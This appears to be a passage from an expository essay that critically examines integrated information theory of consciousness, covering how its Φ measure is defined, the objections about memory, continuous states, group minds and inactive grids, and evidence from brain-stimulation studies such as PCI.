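The eight wires come from Barbosa, Marshall and colleagues (2020), in *A measure for intrinsic information*, who argue that IIT's postulates single out the third measure. They imagine someone sealed in a room who sees symbols on a screen and has to pass them on. An engineer outside could use an error-correcting code to recover the one reliable bit. The person inside cannot, and sees the right symbol only once in 128 transmissions. Barbosa and colleagues think a measure for use in IIT should take the insider's view,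 and they require three properties:

- **Causality.** The measure is zero only when the two distributions are identical.
- **Specificity.** The measure is the largest value that any single state contributes.
- **Intrinsicality.** Adding a noiseless channel adds its information to the total. Adding a pure-noise channel with *m* states divides the total by *m*.

They prove that the intrinsic difference, the largest value of *p* × log(*p*/*q*), is the only measure with all three properties, up to a constant that sets the unit.

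The theorem is correct, so the question is whether the postulates imply the three properties. *Mechanism Integrated Information*, a later paper from the same group, links causality to the postulate of existence and intrinsicality to the requirement to take the system's own perspective. Causality is easy to accept, but it excludes very little, since Kullback–Leibler divergence has it too. Specificity excludes any measure that sums over states, but the axiom behind it is only that an experience is "this one", and a sum over many states can describe a specific situation.

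The division by *m* matters even more. The requirement Barbosa and colleagues state in words is that noise should lower the measure, and many functions meet it. Multiplying the logarithm by the square root of *p* instead of by *p* would also meet it, but noise would then lower the result by a factor of the square root of *m*, and the unit in the example would score about 0.51. Barbosa and colleagues choose *m* because the noisy channel is *m* times less likely to deliver the right symbol. This reason is sensible if a nearly right symbol is useless to the receiver, but weaker if the receiver could use part of the symbol. The axioms don't settle which kind of receiver a conscious system resembles.

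Even a unique measure would not guarantee a unique Φ, because one must still decide which distributions to compare. In their revision, Mayner and colleagues keep the intrinsic difference but use it a second time, to compare perfectly deterministic behaviour with the unit's own. This second comparison gives a cap on φ_s, which lowers φ_s from about 0.44 to about 0.42 for the unit above.

### Systems with memory and continuous states

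Even after a formula for Φ is chosen, it may not always give a value. Barrett and Mediano (2019), in *The Phi measure of integrated information is not well-defined for general physical systems*, argue that a fundamental physical quantity should have a value for every physical system, and that the Φ of IIT 3.0 does not. They set aside the practical difficulty of computing it.

One of their three objections concerns the earth mover's distance, which requires a distance between states. Suppose two states differ by 1 in the value of one unit and by 2 in the value of another. The distance is 3 if one adds the differences, about 2.24 if one uses the Pythagorean theorem, and 2 if one takes the larger difference, and IIT gives no reason to prefer any of these. IIT 4.0 avoids this objection because the intrinsic difference uses only probabilities. The other two objections still apply, since Albantakis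 and colleagues assume a finite number of states and a next state that depends only on the present one.

A unit X that copies its own state from two steps back shows the trouble with memory. Suppose X is now on. The probability that it will be on at the next step is 1 if it was on a step ago and 0 if it was off. If we treat it as equally likely to have been on or off, the probability is 1/2. The transition probability matrix needs a single number for this probability, but X's present state does not determine it.

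Barrett and Mediano consider a repair that assigns equal probabilities to all the states in a long stretch of the past and checks whether the result converges as the stretch grows. It does for X, because only one earlier step matters. Their counterexample is a random walk, a number that goes up or down by 1 with equal probability at each step, where we record only whether the number is above some threshold. A number above the threshold can stop being above it at the next step only if it is one step above and then goes down, so the probability of staying above depends on how likely it is to be one step above. A uniform distribution would have to spread probability equally over an unlimited range of numbers, and no such distribution exists.

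Kleiner and Tull suggested working with a system's whole future trajectory instead of just its next state. Barrett and colleagues reply that the problem returns when one cuts the system. To cut A off from B, one replaces A's present state with noise and calculates what B will do. But if B responds to what A did two steps earlier, replacing only A's present state leaves B's next state undetermined. One would also have to specify A's history, which the future trajectory does not include.

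A defender of IIT has a better reply in some cases. A device that copies its state from two steps back must store that state somewhere. If a memory cell M holds it, then X and M swap values at each step, like the two units in McQueen and colleagues' example, and the pair is Markovian. X alone also gets a definite score, which is zero, because IIT 4.0 treats M as background and holds it at its actual present value when assessing effects, so X's next state is the same whatever its present state is.

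Barrett and colleagues object that IIT compares all possible grains of description to find the maximum, so a single non-Markovian grain leaves the result undefined. Mayner and colleagues outline a procedure for coarse grains. It starts from the transition probabilities of the smallest units, follows them over several steps, and compresses the results into probabilities for larger units. If there is a finite Markovian model of the smallest units, this should produce a number at each grain. The random walk has no such model because it has unlimited states, and nobody has one for brains. Barrett and Mediano cite evidence of non-Markovian behaviour in brain activity at scales from EEG recordings down to currents through single membrane channels.

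The remaining objection concerns continuous quantities such as a neuron's voltage. IIT gives all possible states equal weight, which is impossible if the voltage has no exact limits. Even if it is bounded, one must choose which variable to weight evenly, because probabilities spread evenly over a voltage are not spread evenly over its square. One could divide the range into bins, but then the result may depend on the number of bins. Under the 2023 formula, a unit that perfectly copies its own value scores 1 with two bins and 10 with 1,024, and the score keeps rising as the bins get finer. The later revision gives a score of zero in this case. Barrett and colleagues are still unsure whether the theory's quantities stay bounded in general.

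They suggest that consciousness might be calculated from a system's structure at an instant, perhaps that of its electromagnetic field, without reference to past or future states. This would avoid the problem of missing probabilities, but it would give up IIT's definition of physical existence as cause–effect power, on which all the postulates rest. Barrett and colleagues are agnostic about whether anyone can revise the algorithm to make it both well defined and compatible with fundamental physics. If someone did, they add, a proof would still be needed that no other algorithm fits the axioms.

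## Does Φ measure consciousness? The 2022 exchange in Behavioral and Brain Sciences

A formula could give every physical system one definite Φ and still measure something other than consciousness. Merker, Williford and Rudrauf argue that IIT's formula does this in *The integrated information theory of consciousness: A case of mistaken identity* (2021). *Behavioral and Brain Sciences*, which prints long articles alongside short replies by other researchers, published 23 commentaries on the paper, including one by Tononi and seven colleagues. Merker, Williford and Rudrauf replied in *The integrated information theory of consciousness: Unmasked and identified* (2022).

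Merker and colleagues examine whether Φ has "construct validity", which an intelligence test has if its scores reflect intelligence and not, say, reading speed. They look at Φ's formal properties, its relation to the main features of consciousness, and whether it varies with consciousness in practice. They conclude that Φ measures how efficiently a network whose parts do different things acts on itself as a whole. Large power grids, gene-regulation networks, some circuit boards and social networks may do this too. Merker and colleagues consider the implication that such systems are conscious to be evidence against IIT, but IIT's developers accept it.

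If Φ doesn't measure consciousness, there should be another reason why conscious brains have a high Φ. The critics suggest that in humans, networks with high Φ may serve memory consolidation, the process that makes recent memories last. A memory of a dinner, for example, combines faces, tastes and conversation, which different regions of the cortex process, so those regions have to influence one another while remaining specialised. Waking brains could then have a high Φ because they are storing memories, whether or not Φ has anything to do with experience.

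### Information transfer

The critics say that Φ measures the efficacy of "global information transfer". Tononi, Boly and colleagues reply in *IIT, half masked and half disfigured* (2022) that IIT's account of experience has nothing to do with information transfer.

They are right in the usual sense of the phrase. A wire that has only ever carried a 0 transfers no information, because the receiver could have predicted every signal. IIT's measure depends on how the wire would respond to either input, not on its actual traffic, so under the 2023 formula an idle wire scores 1 bit, the same as a busy one. A network can therefore have a high Φ while nothing is happening in it.

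But the idle wire still has what engineers call capacity, the most information it could carry per signal, which is 1 bit. The critics could restate their claim as saying that Φ measures a network's capacity to affect itself as a whole, which is close to what IIT's developers mean by cause–effect power. The two sides would then roughly agree about what Φ measures but still disagree about whether that is consciousness.

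The critics also write that IIT identifies consciousness with integrated information, but the current theory identifies an experience with a cause–effect structure and uses Φ only to measure its quantity. The older wording did come from IIT's developers. The psychologist Max Velmans (2022), in *Functional theories can describe many features of conscious phenomenology*, quotes the claim that consciousness "is one and the same as integrated information" and traces it to Tononi's 2008 paper. Correcting the identity claim does little to answer the objection about power grids, since any system with a positive Φ also has a cause–effect structure.

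Tononi and colleagues' more important complaint is that the critics consider only two of the five axioms, information and integration. Many things are both differentiated and integrated, so it matters whether the other three axioms rule many of them out. Composition rules out few, because even a power grid has parts with causes and effects inside the grid, so any further narrowing would have to come from intrinsicality and exclusion.

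### Existing for itself

A thermostat switches its heater on, the heater warms the thermostat, and the thermostat switches the heater off again. This loop has cause–effect power upon itself, as the intrinsicality postulate requires, yet most people would not conclude that it exists for itself in the way an experience does. In the axiom, "for itself" means that a subject has the experience, whereas in the postulate it means that causal influence returns to where it started.

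IIT's defenders can fairly reply that they are proposing an identity, and that two very different descriptions can refer to the same thing, as "water" and "H₂O" do. But chemists had a great deal of evidence that water is H₂O, and using the word "intrinsic" in both the axiom and the postulate does not provide evidence of that kind.

Merker and colleagues argue that IIT lacks the point of view from which someone has an experience. Rudrauf, Williford and others have developed a model of consciousness that starts from this point of view and describes it with projective geometry, the mathematics behind perspective drawing. To someone standing on a railway line, the track looks a tenth as wide at 100 metres as at 10, and the rails seem to meet at the horizon. Projective geometry includes such meeting points, which ordinary geometry lacks. How the scene looks depends on where the viewer stands.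 Rudrauf and colleagues have used the model to explain why the moon looks larger near the horizon.

IIT has an account of spatial experience, which Barrett and colleagues consider one of its achievements. If five units are arranged in a line, each connected in both directions to its neighbours, there are 31 ways to choose one or more of them, but only 15 are unbroken stretches. Any other choice, such as units 1, 2 and 5, can be separated into pieces without cutting a direct connection, so it contributes nothing as a whole. In a two-dimensional grid, the contiguous sets overlap in the same pattern as the regions a person can pick out in their visual field. According to IIT, this is why the field feels extended. IIT explains the feeling that time flows in a similar way, using a chain whose connections run in one direction.

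This explanation covers extension but doesn't place a viewer anywhere. Tononi and his colleagues wouldn't see the omission as a gap in the axioms, since they think experiences without space or a self are conceivable. They would still need to show how a cause–effect structure produces a viewpoint in the many experiences that have one. Barrett and colleagues doubt that IIT can capture every feature of human consciousness, and mention the sense of self, metacognition (awareness of one's own mental states) and the capacity to suffer.

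Velmans calls the case against Φ "decisive" but thinks the proposed replacement has the same weakness. A guided missile can calculate its position in the surrounding terrain without being conscious, and projective geometry doesn't explain the taste of coffee. His objection applies to any theory on which consciousness appears once a system performs some function, because one can always ask why that function produces experience. He prefers the view that consciousness in some primitive form has existed as long as matter has. So he agrees with the critics that Φ fails, but not that a theory becomes unscientific when it approaches panpsychism.

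### Group minds and the exclusion postulate

Tononi and colleagues answer the social network example by arguing that exclusion rules out group minds. Suppose, with invented numbers, that two people are talking, and each has a substrate with a φ_s of 100, while the φ_s of the pair is 2. Because the pair overlaps with substrates that have a higher φ_s, IIT attributes no experience of its own to the pair. The same would be true of a network of a million people if even one member had a higher φ_s than the network.

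However, nobody can apply this rule to real people without computing φ_s for both the people and the group. When we hear "I am conscious", we cannot yet use IIT to determine whether the system speaking is the person, part of the person's brain, or a group the person belongs to. A defender might still find the usual ranking plausible, because the neurons in one brain affect one another far more richly than two people do through speech, and φ_s depends on a system's weakest link. But φ_s also depends on noise, the grain of description and the choice of measure, so richer connections don't guarantee that a brain scores higher than a group.

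Exclusion is less useful against the example of power grids, because a grid has no people among its components whose φ_s could exceed its own. If a part of the grid or a larger system containing it has a higher φ_s, then the grid isn't conscious, but that part or larger system may be. Exclusion decides which of several overlapping candidates is conscious and can't rule them all out, so a defender who wants that result has to argue that every candidate has a φ_s of zero.

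The exclusion axiom requires only that an experience have definite borders, so it is compatible with group minds. Part of a person's brain, the person, and a crowd that includes the person could each have their own definite experience. Only the exclusion postulate rules out experiences in the brain part and the crowd alongside the person's.

Suppose a bacterium has a φ_s of 0.3, and a microbiome, a community of microbes, has a φ_s of 0.4 whenever the bacterium belongs to it. The rule implies that the bacterium has a tiny experience on its own, loses it on joining the community, and regains it on leaving. Its internal workings and its own φ_s can stay the same throughout, because IIT treats whatever lies outside a candidate system as background. Likewise, if two people's brains became linked closely enough, one joint experience would replace their separate ones.

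Hedda Hassel Mørch argued in 2019 that this conflicts with the claim that consciousness is intrinsic, since whether the bacterium is conscious depends on its surroundings. Barrett and colleagues reply that intrinsicality requires only that an experience be independent of any outside observer's point of view, so outside matter can still affect it. Their reading removes the contradiction and fits the weaker axiom of IIT 4.0, but it means giving up the stronger claim, which Bayne found in IIT 3.0, that whether something is conscious depends on that thing alone. IIT's defenders can't both keep the exclusion postulate and use that stronger claim against externalists.

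### Panpsychism and inactive grids

Barrett and colleagues also infer from exclusion that every piece of matter belongs to exactly one substrate at any given time, the set containing it that has the highest φ_s. Substrates therefore fill space and time without gaps or overlaps, and their borders shift as matter moves. Nearly all substrates have almost no experience, and IIT's developers call these "ontological dust". Barrett and colleagues do not think this form of panpsychism counts against the theory, because every known position on consciousness has implausible consequences. They suggest that anyone uncomfortable with it could call the dust "proto-conscious" and reserve "conscious" for richer structures.

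Tononi and colleagues instead say the theory predicts that only select physical substrates can support consciousness. The two descriptions are partly compatible, because a table could consist of countless conscious specks without being conscious itself. But a mosaic without gaps also requires every piece of matter to belong to some set with a φ_s above zero, and the formula doesn't guarantee this. For example, a perfectly predictable unit that interacts with nothing scores zero under the 2025 revision.

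Relabelling the dust would not help with larger systems. In 2014 the computer scientist Scott Aaronson raised an objection to IIT based on simple networks of logic gates. If each gate in a two-dimensional grid connects to its nearest neighbours, Φ grows without limit as one adds gates, even when all the gates are inactive. If Φ is the quantity of consciousness, a big enough grid that does nothing is more conscious than any human. (The 2025 revision gives perfectly reliable gates a φ_s of zero, but slightly noisy ones can still score above zero.)

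Barrett and colleagues respond by separating Φ from the overall level of consciousness. They suggest describing a system by at least three quantities:

- its average Φ over a period of time
- how much its cause–effect structure varies over that period
- how complex the structure is

An inactive grid would score high only on the first. It would experience an empty space in which nothing ever happened, and they regard this as minimal consciousness however large the grid is.

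This makes the grid less of a problem for IIT, although the argument from lack of change is not very convincing. A pain that stays the same for an hour is no less of an experience. The appeal to complexity is stronger, since an empty field has little in it, but accepting it means giving up IIT's claim that Φ alone gives the quantity of consciousness. Barrett and colleagues seem willing to do this. They write that it is "not well-defined" which aspect of experience Φ captures, and that Aaronson's example challenges the usefulness of Φ, not the whole theory.

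The theory's panpsychism was also an issue in a 2025 dispute in *Nature Neuroscience* over whether IIT is scientific. Researchers writing as "IIT-Concerned" criticised the theory, and Tononi and his colleagues defended it.

### Evidence from stimulating the brain

Some commentators proposed that consciousness resides in the brainstem, or that integrated information measures agency. The critics' response deals separately with claims that the problem of consciousness is already solved or can never be solved. In *A call for comparing theories of consciousness and data sharing*, Eagleman, Eagleman and colleagues (2022) grant that some of the critics' arguments have merit but think it is too early to discard IIT. They want independent tests that use shared data to compare theories.

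In *Measures of differentiation and integration*, Massimini, Sarasso and colleagues (2022) raise the best-known evidence that IIT's defenders cite, the perturbational complexity index (PCI). To measure it, researchers stimulate a patch of cortex with a magnetic pulse and record the brain's electrical response through electrodes on the scalp. In people who are awake, the response spreads widely and differs from one electrode to another. In deep sleep and under anaesthesia, it stays close to the stimulated spot and looks much the same wherever it appears.

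PCI quantifies this difference by measuring how hard the recorded response is to compress. A local response compresses easily because most of the record is blank, and so does a widespread but uniform response, because the signal at one electrode predicts the signals at the others. Only a response that is both widespread and varied scores high, which is why IIT's defenders see PCI as a measure of both integration and differentiation. PCI is reliably lower in deep sleep and anaesthesia than in wakefulness, as IIT predicts, and doctors have used it to assess brain-injured patients who cannot respond.

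Merker and colleagues object that memory is a confound. Someone who wakes from deep sleep and reports nothing may have had no experience, or may have had one but formed no memory of it. If the network property underlying PCI serves memory, a low score could indicate that the brain has stopped forming memories without showing whether experience has stopped too.

People with severe amnesia can hold a conversation and forget it minutes later, so experience doesn't depend on lasting memories. This weakens the critics' alternative but doesn't refute it, because amnesia often results from damage to the hippocampus, and the rest of the cortex may still contribute to memory as it normally does. A high PCI in such patients would therefore fit both explanations. The confound also affects other theories of consciousness, because researchers who study sleep and anaesthesia nearly always rely on what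 people later remember.

Barrett and colleagues distinguish an approximation from a proxy. Newton's theory of gravity gives an approximation to a rocket's path, because physicists can also calculate the path from Einstein's theory and put a limit on the error. Gross domestic product is only a proxy for a country's standard of living, because no formula connects the two. PCI is a proxy for Φ in this sense, because nobody can limit the error in an estimate of a brain's Φ while that Φ has no defined value. Researchers have, however, found some relation between PCI and an earlier version of Φ in small systems of logic gates. Other proxies for Φ often disagree with one another, and the same change to a simulated system can make one rise and another fall.

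According to Barrett and colleagues, measures such as PCI reflect at most two of the six axioms of IIT 4.0. This weakens Tononi and colleagues' complaint that the critics considered only two axioms, because the theory's best evidence has the same limitation. The reply about group minds depends on the exclusion axiom, which PCI does not test. The PCI results also fit what Barrett and colleagues call "weak" IIT, which looks for brain measures that correlate with consciousness without identifying consciousness with any of them. They arguably fit global neuronal workspace theory too.

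A collaboration called INTREPID plans to test a more distinctive claim. According to IIT, a neuron that could fire but doesn't still contributes to an experience. Preventing that neuron from firing should therefore change the experience, even though the neuron was already silent. The experimenters want to compare people's experiences when neurons are silent but able to fire with their experiences when the same neurons are prevented from firing. Real neurons are never completely silent, so the comparison will be imperfect. A difference would support IIT's claim that experience depends on what neurons could do as well as on what they are doing, but it could not show that Φ measures consciousness, because the test doesn't use Φ.
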